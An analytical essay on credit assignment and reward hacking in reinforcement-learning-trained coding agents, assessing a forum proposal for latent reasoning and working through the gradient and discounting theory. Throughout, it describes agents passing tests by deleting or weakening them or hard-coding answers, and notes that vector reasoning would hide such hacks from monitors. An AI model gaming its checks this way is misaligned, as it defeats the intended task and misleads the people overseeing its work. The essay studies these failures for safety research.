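# Credit assignment horizon and reward hacking in AI agents

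## The proposal and the terms it depends on

In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, a program scores the result, and an update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. AI companies use this method to teach language models to reason at length and to work as agents, which carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a code editor or a web browser. The method has two long-standing problems. The first, credit assignment, is working out which earlier choices deserve reinforcement for a reward that arrives later. The second, reward hacking or specification gaming, occurs when a system scores well on the reward as written but fails the task its designers intended.

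In 2026, a writer on the online forum LessWrong proposed a change to training that bears on both credit assignment and reward hacking. Common training methods treat every word of an agent's reasoning as a separate choice to reinforce or discourage. The proposal would make the reasoning differentiable and count only the agent's outward actions as choices. The writer hoped this would make training easier and leave fewer openings for reward hacking. There are also reasons to expect more hacking, and no published experiment appears to have trained an agent this way and counted its hacks.

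### A coding agent at work

Suppose a company trains an agent to repair software, and one exercise asks it to fix a small calendar program that crashes on 29 February. The agent is a language model, so it produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It writes some reasoning, then a tool call, which is a short command for a computer to execute, such as opening a file, replacing some lines or running a test. The computer returns the output, and the agent reads it and reasons again. One cycle of reasoning, acting and seeing the result is a turn. For illustration, say the exercise takes 20 turns, each with 500 tokens of reasoning and 30 tokens of commands. The whole episode then contains 10,000 tokens of reasoning and 600 tokens of commands.

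A process called the grader then produces the training reward, a single number for all 10,600 tokens of work. For code, graders commonly run unit tests, which are short checks that compare a program's output with a known right answer. According to the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the reward is usually 1 if every test passes and 0 if any test fails, though some developers give partial credit.

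That number is a proxy reward. The training software computes it, but the company wants a calendar that works. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write the true objective as r\* and the proxy as r̃, and call the proxy misspecified whenever it ranks outcomes differently from r\*. In their terms, reward hacking occurs when training shifts probability towards outputs that maximise r̃ while r\* gets worse. In the calendar exercise, the agent could add a line that returns the expected answer for the one date in the tests. If it can write to the folder that contains the tests, it could delete the failing test. Either way, the reward would be 1 and the calendar would still crash in the next leap year.

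The literature is divided on how much this matters when the grader is a set of tests. According to the textbook, most developers use tests without a learned reward model because models are robust to over-optimisation in such domains. *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, a lecture on the textbook's website, says that mathematics and code provide unambiguous rewards, which avoid the hacking problems of training on human preferences. Wang and colleagues disagree, arguing that tests are objective but narrow, and their catalogue of hacks lists rewriting tests as a typical exploit in agentic coding. The optimistic view has some merit for a model that only submits an answer, but it applies less well to an agent with write access to its own tests.

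### How one number reaches ten thousand tokens

According to *Reflections on Neuralese*, a language model runs its input through a series of layers and converts the last resulting vector into a probability distribution over possible next tokens. The software then draws one token from that distribution. Each token of reasoning is therefore a random draw, which reinforcement learning can treat as an action.

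Policy-gradient methods work on exactly these draws. They sample actions and raise the probability of those that came before an above-average reward. A popular version is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. GRPO runs the same exercise several times and compares the attempts, which researchers call rollouts, with one another. Each rollout gets an advantage:

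advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

If two of eight rollouts of the calendar exercise pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing rollout has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. Basic GRPO applies a rollout's advantage to every token in it. The tokens of turn 17, where the agent spotted the leap-year error, get +1.73, and so do the tokens of turn 3, where it misread an error message and wasted some time. One episode isn't enough to tell the useful turn from the wasteful one. The average update moves in the right direction only over many episodes, as misreadings turn up more often in failures than in successes. The lecture on reasoning models still lists credit assignment over long horizons as a major research problem.

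Now suppose one of the two passing rollouts passed because the agent deleted the failing test. That rollout also has an advantage of +1.73, and so does every token of the reasoning that led to the deletion. The update therefore reinforces the hack as much as the real fix in the other passing rollout.

### What the proposer suggested

The reasoning discussed so far is text reasoning, or chain of thought. *What is neuralese and why is it bad?* (Linch, 2026) explains it as a loop in which the model makes one pass through its layers, writes an intermediate thought in ordinary language, and takes that text as input for another pass. Latent reasoning uses the same loop, but the model feeds continuous vectors back into itself instead of text. Forum writers call the result neuralese.

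Neuralese is attractive because it can carry more information than text. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, another forum post, repeats an estimate that a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries about as much information as one floating-point number, while the vectors inside the model hold thousands of such numbers. The post defines neuralese as chains of more than 10,000 heavy operations, such as matrix multiplications, with no readable step between them. A present-day model performs up to about 500 in sequence in a single pass before it produces a readable token. Linch wrote in September 2026 that no publicly available model was known to reason in neuralese.

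The LessWrong proposer cared instead that training software can compute how a small change at any step of the reasoning would have altered the final answer. This is possible because a vector passes straight back into the model, with no random draw to interrupt the chain of derivatives that ordinary neural-network training relies on. The technique for computing this, backpropagation through time, is decades old.

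The proposer mainly intended the idea for a problem unrelated to agents. Unit tests or a proof checker such as Lean can grade some tasks exactly, but not others, such as inventing a joke. For those, humans cannot score the huge number of attempts that training generates, so developers usually grade them with a reward model, a second model trained to predict the scores people would give. The model being trained may then learn to trick the reward model, for instance by including instructions to the grader in its answer.

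Supervised fine-tuning needs no grader. Developers collect answers they know to be good and train the model to give those answers higher probability. But a model that thinks before it answers also needs to learn to think better, and a collection of good jokes, for example, rarely includes the reasoning that produced them. The proposer argued that with latent reasoning, developers could supply only the good answers and backpropagate through all the reasoning that preceded them. There would be no reward model to exploit. The proposer accepted that imitating known answers gives up some of reinforcement learning's power to go beyond human ability, but thought this a small loss on tasks of this kind.

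One reader replied that the conclusion does not follow. A developer can pursue the same objective with text reasoning, and also without a reward model, by using the probability of the known good answer as the reward in a policy-gradient method. Any safety the scheme offers therefore comes from the choice of objective, and the reader saw no argument that exact derivatives lead to a better-behaved model than sampling does. The proposer answered that sampling would need so many more examples that developers would in practice go back to reward models. The reader doubted this, expecting backpropagation to reduce the computing power needed but not the number of examples. The proposer's main argument therefore depends on a claim about efficiency that neither side had tested.

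The proposer acknowledged that the argument is weaker still for agents. An agent's commands change files on another machine, and gradients can't be backpropagated through a file system. Agents will therefore need reinforcement learning, as well as reward models where exact grading is impossible. The post briefly claims two benefits for agents. First, developers could backpropagate through the stretches of pure reasoning and count only the remaining tokens as actions, which would shorten what the proposer calls the "effective trajectory length". Second, the agent would have fewer ways to manipulate the reward model, because the latent reasoning would never reach it.

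Hacking comes up only in the claim about concealment, which covers less than it seems to. Unit tests do not read an agent's reasoning, so concealing it would change nothing on the calendar exercise. When a reward model does the grading, developers can already withhold text reasoning from it. The proposer agreed in the discussion below the post, calling it an "unforced error" to let the reward model see the chain of thought. So any distinctive effect the proposal has on reward hacking in agents must come mostly from the change in what counts as an action.

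### Three quantities called a horizon

To say that this change "shortens the horizon" invites confusion, because the word can refer to three quantities that vary independently.

Decision count is the number of sampled choices in one episode whose probabilities the training update adjusts. Reward span is how far back in an episode a reward can reinforce choices. Task length is how much work the task takes, measured in steps, lines of code or the time a skilled person would need. The calendar exercise, which would take a skilled person perhaps an hour, can be altered to change any one of these without changing the other two.

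| Version of the exercise | Decision count | Reward span | Task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text reasoning, one final test score | 10,600 | 20 turns | 1 hour |
| Latent reasoning with backpropagation, one final test score | 600 | 20 turns | 1 hour |
| Text reasoning, each turn reinforced only by its own score | 10,600 | 1 turn | 1 hour |
| Text reasoning, a harder repair within the same 20 turns and token budget | 10,600 | 20 turns | 1 day |

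The version that scores each turn separately is an example of myopic training, in which each step is reinforced only by feedback on that step. The agent still makes the same number of decisions, but a move in turn 3 gets no credit for a benefit that appears in turn 17. In the harder repair, each command does more work, perhaps by running a tool that rewrites many files at once, so a longer job fits into the same number of tokens. In real tasks, decision count and reward span usually grow with task length, because a day's work usually takes more turns and tokens than an hour's. A finding that agents hack more on long tasks therefore cannot be used on its own to tell which of the three is responsible.

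The proposal directly reduces only the number of decisions. Credit from the final test score would still be assigned as far back as the first command of the first turn, and the bug would be no easier to fix. Developers might set longer tasks if training became cheaper, but that isn't part of the method.

The fall from 10,600 to 600 decisions is a best case. A model that reasons in vectors must still decide when to stop reasoning and act, and a reader of the post objected that this is a yes-or-no choice with no ordinary derivative. If the model made that choice at random after each of 10,000 vectors, and training adjusted the odds each time, the decision count would return to 10,600. The proposer suggested either fixing the length of reasoning, which would give easy turns too many steps and hard turns too few, or letting the model choose whether to continue for another block of steps. With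 blocks of 100 vectors, the calendar exercise would have about 100 such choices and a decision count of roughly 700. That is still a large reduction, so the objection weakens the proposal but doesn't defeat it.

### Less hacking or more?

Hacking might fall if exact derivatives let the update concentrate on the reasoning that produced the successful commands. Under GRPO, a passing rollout reinforces everything in it, including thoughts about how the tests work that had no bearing on the pass. With enough repetition, some of those thoughts may become habits. A more concentrated update would reinforce fewer of them. This argument goes beyond the post, which links reduced hacking only to the reward model's narrower view, but it is the natural way to connect more precise credit assignment with better behaviour.

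More precise credit assignment still optimizes the proxy reward. When the agent passes by deleting a test, a more precise update better targets and strengthens the reasoning that led to the deletion. Wang and colleagues attribute reward hacking to three forces: the compression of complicated human aims into a simple score, the adaptation of models and evaluators to each other, and the search pressure of training, which pushes a model toward behavior that keeps the score high while real quality drops. More efficient training applies more of that search pressure for the same money.

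Developers would also find the resulting hacks harder to notice. A monitor, a system that looks for misbehaviour and need not affect the reward, can read reasoning in English but has no comparable way to read reasoning in vectors. Some forum writers think this loss is smaller than it appears. *Latent reasoning models might be a good thing?* argues that readable reasoning is fragile and probably will not last as models grow, and that training on a model's outputs may distort latent reasoning less than written reasoning.

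Even if all of this about credit is true, which prediction to believe depends on why agents hack. Better credit assignment should help if agents hack mainly because noisy updates reinforce accidents, but it will make them learn the hack sooner if they hack because it is the easiest route to a high score. In the calendar exercise, the easy route looks like the bigger danger, because deleting a test takes one command and works every time.

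## Theory: what changes in the gradient when reasoning is differentiated

To improve a model, training software estimates a gradient, which measures how much the expected reward would change if each parameter, taken separately, rose slightly. The proposal changes how the software makes this estimate. The comparison below, first with text reasoning and then with latent reasoning, changes only the decision count. The reward span and task length stay the same, and there is no discounting.

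### The gradient with sampled reasoning

Call the model's parameters θ, a whole episode τ, its reasoning tokens z, its command tokens a and its proxy reward R(τ). Training tries to raise the expected reward, which is a sum over all possible episodes:

J(θ) = Σ p(τ) R(τ)

A test suite has no slope that software could follow, since it returns only 1 or 0. The parameters affect J solely by making some episodes likelier than others. Policy-gradient methods exploit a rule of calculus, that the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm (∇p = p ∇log p). Substituting this into the sum gives

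∇J = average of [ R(τ) ∇log p(τ) ]

and software can estimate an average by running episodes.

The probability of an episode is a long product, with one factor for each reasoning token, each command token and each response from the computer. The logarithm turns the product into a sum. Given the commands, the computer's responses do not depend on θ, so their terms drop out. What remains is

∇J = average of [ (R − b) × ( Σ ∇log π(z) + Σ ∇log π(a) ) ]

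Here π is the probability the model assigned to a token given everything before it, and each ∇log π is called a score. Subtracting the baseline b, which in GRPO is the group's mean reward, reduces noise. It leaves the average gradient unchanged as long as b does not depend on the token, because a score averages to zero over the possible draws. This is because any change that makes one token more likely lowers the total probability of the others.

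### The gradient with latent reasoning

*Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) gives a general method for estimating gradients in programs that mix random draws with deterministic calculations. It represents the program as a graph. Input nodes hold the parameters, deterministic nodes calculate a value from the preceding nodes, and stochastic nodes sample a value from a distribution that the preceding nodes determine. Some nodes are costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed.

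Their main theorem splits the gradient of the expected cost into two parts. The first has a term for every stochastic node that θ can reach through deterministic nodes only, equal to that node's score times the sum of the costs downstream of it. The second has a term for every cost that θ can reach through deterministic nodes only, equal to that cost's ordinary derivative with respect to θ.

In an agent with text reasoning, every token is a stochastic node. Latent reasoning turns the reasoning nodes into deterministic ones. Each vector h is now a fixed function of the previous vector, the text so far and θ. The model draws nothing at these steps, so they have no scores, and the gradient becomes

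∇J = average of [ (R − b) × Σ d/dθ log π(a | h) ]

The reasoning has not disappeared from the formula. The derivative d/dθ is a total derivative, which includes the effect of θ on the command's probability by way of every latent vector. If a command depends on the last of n vectors, then

d log π(a)/dθ = ∂log π/∂θ + Σᵢ (∂log π/∂hₙ)(∂hₙ/∂hₙ₋₁) … (∂hᵢ₊₁/∂hᵢ)(∂hᵢ/∂θ)

Backpropagation through time computes this sum. If commands can also look back at earlier vectors, the sum has more paths but the same form.

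For an agent, the second part of the theorem has no terms, because every route from θ to the reward passes through a sampled command. Schulman and colleagues describe such actions as blocking the differentiable path. Nobody has to differentiate through a file system as a result, but this also limits what the proposal can deliver. A latent agent gets exact derivatives of the probability of its commands, but not of its reward, which is still a single number that multiplies every command's score. Since the reward comes after every command, the theorem doesn't justify leaving any command's score out of the gradient.

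Exact derivatives therefore make credit more precise between thoughts and commands, but not between commands and results. In the calendar exercise, a latent vector that influenced no command would get a derivative of zero, whereas a sentence of text that influenced no command would get the full advantage. But a vector that led to a useless command in turn 3 would still get credit whenever the episode passed.

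The proposer's main idea, imitating known good answers, has a stronger theoretical basis than the agent version. Its loss is a smooth function of the latent vectors with no sampling in between, so only the second part of the theorem applies and the derivative of the objective itself is exact. The agent version is an older method, the policy gradient for an agent with a recurrent memory, which Schulman and colleagues derive as one of their examples.

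### From 20,800 scores to 800

A longer exercise than the calendar repair might have 40 turns, each with 500 reasoning tokens and 20 tool-call tokens. With text reasoning, the agent samples 40 × 520 = 20,800 tokens, and each contributes one score to the sum. With latent reasoning, only the 40 × 20 = 800 tool-call tokens have scores.

Each score averages zero whatever came before it, so scores from different draws are uncorrelated and the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances. The variance therefore grows with the number of draws, which Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) compare to a random walk in *The Optimal Token Baseline*. A late reward increases the variance further, because one noisy outcome scales the score at every step. If all scores had equal variance, cutting the number of draws from 20,800 to 800 would divide the variance of the sum by 26 and the sum's typical size by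 about five. Averaging over N episodes divides variance by N, so in this ideal case a developer could reach the same precision with a twenty-sixth of the episodes.

Schulman and colleagues state the rule more loosely, saying that the variance of a score-based estimate rises, often linearly, with the number of sampled dimensions. *Think, then Score* (2026), a paper on reward models for video, writes GRPO's gradient as one advantage times a sum of scores and cites experiments in which variance grew with the length of the response. Li and colleagues describe runs that learn well for hundreds of steps and then collapse when the gradient surges, and they trace the surge to high variance.

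The factor of 26 is only a rough guide, because tokens differ in how much noise they add. Li and colleagues approximate a token's contribution using only the model's output probabilities. The average of their measure over sampled tokens is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. An even choice between two tokens scores 0.5, and a 99-to-1 choice scores 0.02. Long stretches of near-certain tokens therefore add almost no noise, whether they are reasoning or commands.

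*ResT* (2025), a paper on training models to use tools, proves that lower average entropy (less uncertainty about the next token) reduces the variance of the policy gradient. It also reports that open-ended reasoning tokens have higher entropy than structured tokens such as tool names and arguments. Taken alone, this suggests a saving of more than 26, since latent reasoning would remove the noisiest scores.

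But the 800 remaining scores would change. A text agent makes many of its choices in its reasoning. Once it has written "I'll check the date parser first", the command that opens that file is nearly certain. If the reasoning is deterministic, the agent has to make that choice in the command itself to try the same variety of approaches, and an uncertain command has a larger score. Each score also now includes derivatives through hundreds of latent steps. The true saving could therefore be well above or well below 26, and we can't tell which by counting tokens.

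Developers can also reduce the noise without giving up text. Li and colleagues derive a separate baseline for each token position, which weights the rewards in a group by how much score noise each attempt has accumulated up to that point. With 4 attempts per exercise, this matched the performance of groups of 32 and cut the tokens used in training by over 65%. *Credit Assignment Techniques in Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Weber, Heess and colleagues, 2019) extends the graph framework with learned critics, which predict the later cost and replace the observed cost with that prediction. A critic can greatly lower the variance, though errors in its predictions may bias the estimate. A fair comparison would measure latent reasoning against text training that already uses such methods, and its advantage would then be smaller.

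### Long chains of derivatives

The total derivative contains a product of matrices called Jacobians, one for each latent step, that record how a small change in one vector alters the next. *Gradients are Not All You Need* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) explains that this kind of product grows exponentially with the number of steps if the typical step enlarges a small change, and shrinks toward zero if the typical step reduces it. Even a factor of 1.02 per step multiplies a signal by about 20,000 over 500 steps, and a factor of 0.98 divides it by about 24,000.

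Exploding derivatives undo the advantage that latent reasoning was supposed to bring. In a simulated robot task, Metz and colleagues found that the variance of the gradient grew exponentially with the number of steps, even though the average loss looked smooth. They point out that in such cases it can be better to estimate the same gradient from sampled outcomes, even though the system is differentiable.

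Parmas, Rasmussen and colleagues (2018) reached a similar result in *PIPPS* when training controllers inside a learned model of the physical world. Derivatives through the long chain of simulated steps became huge and essentially random in direction. Millions of simulated trajectories would not have been enough to average out the noise, while score-function estimates were accurate with a few hundred. *PIPPS* introduces a method that works backwards through the chain and weights the two kinds of estimate at each step according to their variance.

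These warnings come from robotics and physics, where collisions make small differences grow fast. Such differences may grow more slowly in a language model's reasoning. When readers of the proposal raised the problem, the proposer answered that developers could normalise the gradient at each step or borrow designs from older recurrent networks, which had the same problem. The proposer added that if none of that worked, readers should take the post as claiming that neuralese would be good if it could be trained.

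A small experiment with reasoning models suggests that backpropagating through the whole chain of reasoning can hurt even when the chain is short. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Reasoning Model*, trained a network that refines its answer in eight loops on ARC-AGI 1, a set of abstract visual puzzles. The network solved 36.25% of puzzles at the first attempt when they backpropagated through all eight loops, 39.5% when they used only the last five, and 22.5% when they used only the last one. Differentiating through several loops helped, but using the full depth was already slightly harmful at eight loops, and a turn in the example above has 500. Backpropagating through only the last steps is a standard remedy, but it biases the gradient because the early thoughts get no credit for what they made possible later.

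*Low-Variance Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with ES-Single* (2023) notes that the computation and memory needed to backpropagate through a full sequence also grow in proportion to its length. Text has an advantage over a latent chain because training can process all the tokens in parallel once the agent has written them, while the steps of a latent chain have to run one after another.

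Even a well-behaved, exact gradient of the final loss may carry little information about how to improve the reasoning. *Principled Thoughts for Latent Recursive LLM Systems* (Seddik and Fard, 2026) studied systems in which models pass latent thoughts to one another, or back to themselves, and are trained only on the probability of the correct final answer. When the receiving model can already solve a question on its own, that probability is close to its best value whatever the thought contains, so the thought gets almost no gradient. The researchers found that thoughts about different questions collapsed towards one another. Adding losses that act directly on the thoughts raised accuracy by an average of 3.5 percentage points in the multi-model systems and 3.3 in the single-model ones. They kept the language models frozen and trained only the link between them, so training a whole model might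 turn out differently.

### Both estimators favour the same hack

Suppose an exercise has two turns. In the first, the agent may weaken the tests, for example by loosening a comparison so that any date passes. It does this with probability 0.05 and then always succeeds. Otherwise it works honestly and succeeds with probability 0.2. The expected proxy reward is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.24.

Let a single parameter control the choice. This is a logit ℓ, a number that can take any value and that fixes the probability p of weakening the tests through p = 1/(1 + e^−ℓ). Raising ℓ slightly raises p at the rate p(1 − p), and each unit of probability moved from honest work to the hack gains 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 in reward. The gradient is therefore

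0.05 × 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.038

Suppose the agent reasons in text, makes the choice in one sampled word of that reasoning, and the command follows automatically. The score of that word is 1 − p = 0.95 when the agent decides to weaken the tests and −p = −0.05 when it does not. The average of reward times score is 0.05 × 1 × 0.95 − 0.95 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.038.

With latent reasoning, a vector carries ℓ to the point where the agent samples its command, and the command has the same two possible scores. The average is again 0.038, which is positive, so both methods make the hack more likely. Neither formula has a term that distinguishes an honest pass from a dishonest one, because both estimate the slope of the expected proxy reward, and the hack raises that reward.

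The noise in the two agents' gradient estimates can differ greatly. Suppose ℓ also affects 500 other words in the text agent's reasoning, each an even choice between two options with no bearing on the result. With a baseline of 0.24, the text agent would need roughly 16,000 episodes before the typical error in its estimated gradient fell to the size of the gradient itself. The latent agent has no such words and would need about 17. The example is deliberately more extreme than the case of any real parameter, but it shows that lower variance makes training find a hack sooner when the hack is the easiest route to reward.

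### Testing the replies to the proposal

The formulas help to judge the readers' objections to the post. The discrete decision to stop thinking, for one, is no obstacle to training. You, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via a Surrogate Policy*, trained a gate that gives a probability of stopping after each latent step. The probability of stopping at exactly step t is the gate's value at t times the probability of having continued at every earlier step. Its logarithm joins the log-probability of the answer in the training objective, with the same advantage in front. (Their full method also adds noise to the latent steps and scores those as actions, which gives up the reduction in decision count.)

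Such a gate would bring back about 20,000 random choices in the 40-turn exercise, but most of them would be very lopsided. An agent that thinks for about 500 steps per turn stops at each step with a probability of about 0.002, which scores 0.004 on the measure that Li and colleagues use. The 500 stopping choices in a turn together score about 2, the same as four even choices between two tokens. Most of the noise therefore does not return, and the objection is weaker than it looks from the raw count. A developer can also avoid sampling the stopping choice altogether. Gao and colleagues do this with Adaptive Computation Time, an older technique in which the network assigns a halting probability to each step and passes on a weighted mixture of the results.

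The mathematics bears out the reply that policy gradients can also optimise the probability of a known good answer. With sampled text reasoning, the gradient of that objective is

average of [ log P(answer | reasoning) × ∇log P(reasoning) + ∇log P(answer | reasoning) ]

The first term is a policy gradient that uses the answer's log-probability as the reward, and the second is ordinary supervised learning. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) derives this split, which is the two-part theorem of Schulman and colleagues applied to another setting. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) uses the probability itself instead of its logarithm in a method called VeriFree. VeriFree's gradient has lower variance than the gradient from sampling an answer and checking it, because computing the answer's probability removes the randomness of sampling the answer.

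*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt et al., 2026) compared such rewards on Qwen and Llama models. On mathematics with checkable answers, rewarding the log-probability of the reference answer worked as well as or better than the usual right-or-wrong reward. On long answers that no program can check, it only matched supervised fine-tuning without reasoning, and the models' reasoning shrank to almost nothing. Measures to keep the reasoning long made performance worse. VeriFree made no progress on these answers, because the probability of reproducing a long text exactly is close to zero.

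The proposer wanted latent reasoning for exactly these tasks, where answers cannot be checked, so the evidence gives some support to the proposer's doubts about sampling. It does not show that backpropagation would do better. The reasoning may have dwindled because training on the reference answers did little to encourage it, in which case exact derivatives would not help. The weak signal that Seddik and Fard found in latent systems is consistent with this explanation.

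Latent and text reasoning can be trained on the same objective, so any difference in safety would have to come from the removal of a grader, the model class, or the optimiser's bias. The model class differs if one kind of reasoner can express behaviours that the other cannot. The optimiser's bias is its tendency to find some high-scoring solutions before others.

Developers can remove the grader only where they have good answers to imitate, and there text reasoning can benefit in the same way, as the formula for answer likelihood shows. Training an agent still relies on the grader, and in the two-turn example the weakened tests still return a 1, whichever way the agent reasons.

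Moving from text to latent reasoning changes the model class. A latent agent makes no random draws until it issues a command, and its vectors can hold more information than a token. This might help it find a real fix that a text agent would miss, or a subtler hack. There is no theoretical reason to expect one more than the other, so a claim that this change makes agents safer would need experiments to support it.

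The optimiser's bias is the most promising of these. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) compared reinforcement learning with evolution strategies, which add random noise to all of a model's parameters, score each altered copy and move the parameters towards the copies that did best. They reported that models trained to be concise with reinforcement learning tended to hack the reward unless a penalty was added, while those trained with evolution strategies kept behaving reasonably without one. They think this is because evolution strategies improve the average score of many nearby models, which is harder to hack than the score of a single model. So the choice of optimiser can affect hacking even when the reward stays the same.

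However, the result does little to support the proposal. Evolution strategies use no derivatives, so the gentler method here was the one furthest from exact backpropagation. The copies also chose their most likely token every time, so the method had no sampled tokens to reinforce. But it differs from reinforcement learning in too many other ways for us to attribute the result to the lower decision count.

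A small extension of the two-turn example shows that whether an agent learns to hack can depend on how fast its honest skill improves. In this version, training also adjusts q, the probability that an honest attempt succeeds, through a separate logit. The expected reward is now p + (1 − p)q. Its gradient is p(1 − p)(1 − q) for the hack's logit and (1 − p)q(1 − q) for the skill's logit, or 0.038 and 0.152 at the start. If both logits respond equally fast, the probability of hacking rises from 5% to only about 9% by the time q reaches 99%, and hacking can then add almost nothing to the reward. If the skill's logit moves at a tenth of that speed, with the same reward and starting point, hacking reaches 95% while q rises only from 20% to about 32%.

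Noisy credit could be one reason agents are slow to learn honest repair. A real repair draws on many thoughts over many turns, while weakening a test takes one command, and common optimisers take smaller steps on parameters whose gradients are noisier. If so, cleaner gradients would help the repair more than the hack. This is a better argument for the proposal than the one in the post, but it holds only if noise is what makes honest repair slow to learn. An agent that rarely produces a successful repair has little to learn from, however precise its derivatives are, and the latent gradient still gives the useless commands in a passing episode as much credit as the useful ones.

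## Theory: which kinds of shorter horizon change the incentive to game the reward

Less noisy gradients can change how soon an agent learns to weaken its tests, but they don't change its incentive to do so. That incentive depends on which rewards count towards which actions. Shortening the reward span can therefore remove the incentive for some hacks, while lowering the decision count usually cannot.

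### The discount factor at which the hack stops paying

Training software can limit reward span by discounting. It multiplies a reward that arrives k steps after an action by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ ranges from 0 to 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that is ten steps away counts as 0.35. By a common rule of thumb, the horizon is 1/(1 − γ) steps, or 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, and training is fully myopic. An episode boundary is a sharper limit, because rewards that arrive after it give no credit to actions before it.

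In the two-turn example, weakening the tests cost the agent nothing. Suppose it now costs 0.1 at once, perhaps because a second grader deducts 0.1 for any turn in which the agent edits a test file. The hack then earns −0.1 in the first turn and 1 in the second. Honest work earns nothing in the first turn and an average of 0.2 in the second. Seen from the first turn, the hack's advantage is

(−0.1 + γ × 1) − (γ × 0.2) = 0.8γ − 0.1

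which is positive only when γ is above 0.125. The gradient for the logit that controls the hack is 0.05 × 0.95 times this advantage. It is about 0.033 with no discounting, zero at the threshold and about −0.005 when γ = 0. Below the threshold, training makes the hack rarer.

This result depends on the hack's immediate loss of reward. Without that loss, the hack's advantage is 0.8γ, so training favours the hack at every γ above zero. At γ = 0 the advantage is zero and training neither encourages nor discourages the hack, so an agent that already weakened its tests occasionally would have no reason to stop.

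The threshold also rises with the delay. At γ = 0.9 per turn, the same hack is still worthwhile when the reward comes up to 19 turns later, so moderate discounting would do little to discourage it in the 20-turn calendar exercise. Discounting does not deter a hack that is rewarded in the same turn. An agent that hard-codes the expected answer in its last command gains from doing so even at γ = 0.

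Discounting also discourages honest preparation. Suppose the agent could spend the first turn reading the documentation, which incurs a time penalty of 0.1 and raises its chance of an honest success from 0.2 to 0.6. Reading increases the expected return only if 0.4γ exceeds 0.1, or γ is above 0.25. At γ = 0.2, training would discourage the reading but still encourage the hack. Discounting favors actions with large or early rewards, and a hack that always works has a large expected reward.

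If the software discounts by turn, none of these thresholds depends on how many tokens the agent samples. If it discounts by sampled action, switching to latent reasoning makes the final reward influence earlier turns more. For example, if each turn has 500 reasoning tokens and 20 command tokens, and γ is 0.996 per token, then with text reasoning 520 tokens separate the first turn from the final reward. The reward is multiplied by 0.996⁵²⁰, or 0.124, which is just below the threshold, so the agent has no incentive to hack. With latent reasoning, only the 20 command tokens are sampled, so the reward keeps 92% of its value and the incentive returns. Basic GRPO does not discount, so it would avoid this problem, but a developer who discounts by sampled action would have to reset γ after the switch.

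### Protection against an inaccurate model

One well-known argument for short horizons is that they protect against error. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) study a planner that estimates from data how its environment behaves and then computes the best policy for that estimate. They distinguish the evaluation discount factor γ_eval, which belongs to the real objective, from the planning discount factor γ, which the planner can choose. People usually plan with a γ lower than γ_eval to save computation, but the paper shows that a lower γ can also produce better policies, even when computation is unlimited.

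Their explanation is overfitting. At γ = 0, the best policy takes the action with the highest immediate reward in each state. Barring ties, only one policy does this, however the environment behaves. As γ rises, more policies could be optimal, depending on how the environment behaves. Close to γ = 1, their number reaches at least |A| to the power |S| − 2, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states, which is nearly every policy. With so many candidates and little data, a planner is likely to choose a policy that looks good only because its estimate of the environment is wrong.

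They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the loss from planning this way is no more than

R_max (γ_eval − γ) / ((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)) + (2R_max / (1 − γ)²) √( ln(2|S||A||Π| / δ) / 2n )

Here R_max is the largest possible reward, n is the number of samples for each combination of state and action, and |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ. The first term is the loss from ignoring late rewards, which falls as γ rises. The second is the loss from errors in the model, which grows with γ but shrinks as n increases. The best γ is therefore usually an intermediate value that rises with n.

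Experiments supported this. In 1,000 randomly generated environments with 10 states, 2 actions and a γ_eval of 0.99, the best planning discount factor averaged far below 0.99 and rose with dataset size. A tree-search planner showed the same pattern in RockSample, a standard test problem. The best search depth was always intermediate, and it increased as the number of simulated trajectories rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

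The theorem does not show that a short horizon also protects against an inaccurate model of what the designers want, such as a proxy reward, because it assumes that the planner knows the true reward. A second version lets the planner estimate rewards from samples, but the samples are right on average, so the error still disappears with enough data. A weakened test suite returns 1 every time, so more data only makes the agent more confident in the wrong reward. Choosing the horizon by the bound would mean using the full horizon when data is plentiful, which is the worst choice in the two-turn example.

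It is possible to adapt the proof to a reward that stays wrong. Suppose the proxy differs from the true reward by at most ε at any step and the planner knows everything else exactly. The lemmas behind the theorem then limit the loss to

R_max ( 1/(1 − γ_eval) − 1/(1 − γ) ) + 2ε / (1 − γ)

If ε is less than half of R_max, raising γ always lowers this limit, so the full horizon looks best. If ε is larger, as it is when a worthless repair receives the maximum reward, the limit exceeds the greatest possible loss and is uninformative. The theory therefore gives no general reason to expect a short horizon to help against a misspecified reward.

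These are worst-case bounds, and a short horizon can still help in particular cases. It helps in the two-turn example because the undeserved reward arrives late and the deduction early. Jiang, Singh and Tewari point out in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* that even when a planner's model is accurate, the harm from a short horizon depends on the structure of the rewards and the environment. When the reward is flawed, the most important factor is how long after the hack the undeserved reward arrives.

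### The episode that training actually rewards

Developers can rely on an episode boundary to limit reward span only if the boundary is where they think it is. In *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The intuitive episode is a natural-seeming unit that developers choose, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user, and reward at the end. The incentivised episode is the period over which training directly pressures a model to care about consequences. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, the incentivised episode cannot exceed six months, because no update responded to anything later. It may be much shorter, but developers have to establish this from the details of the training process.

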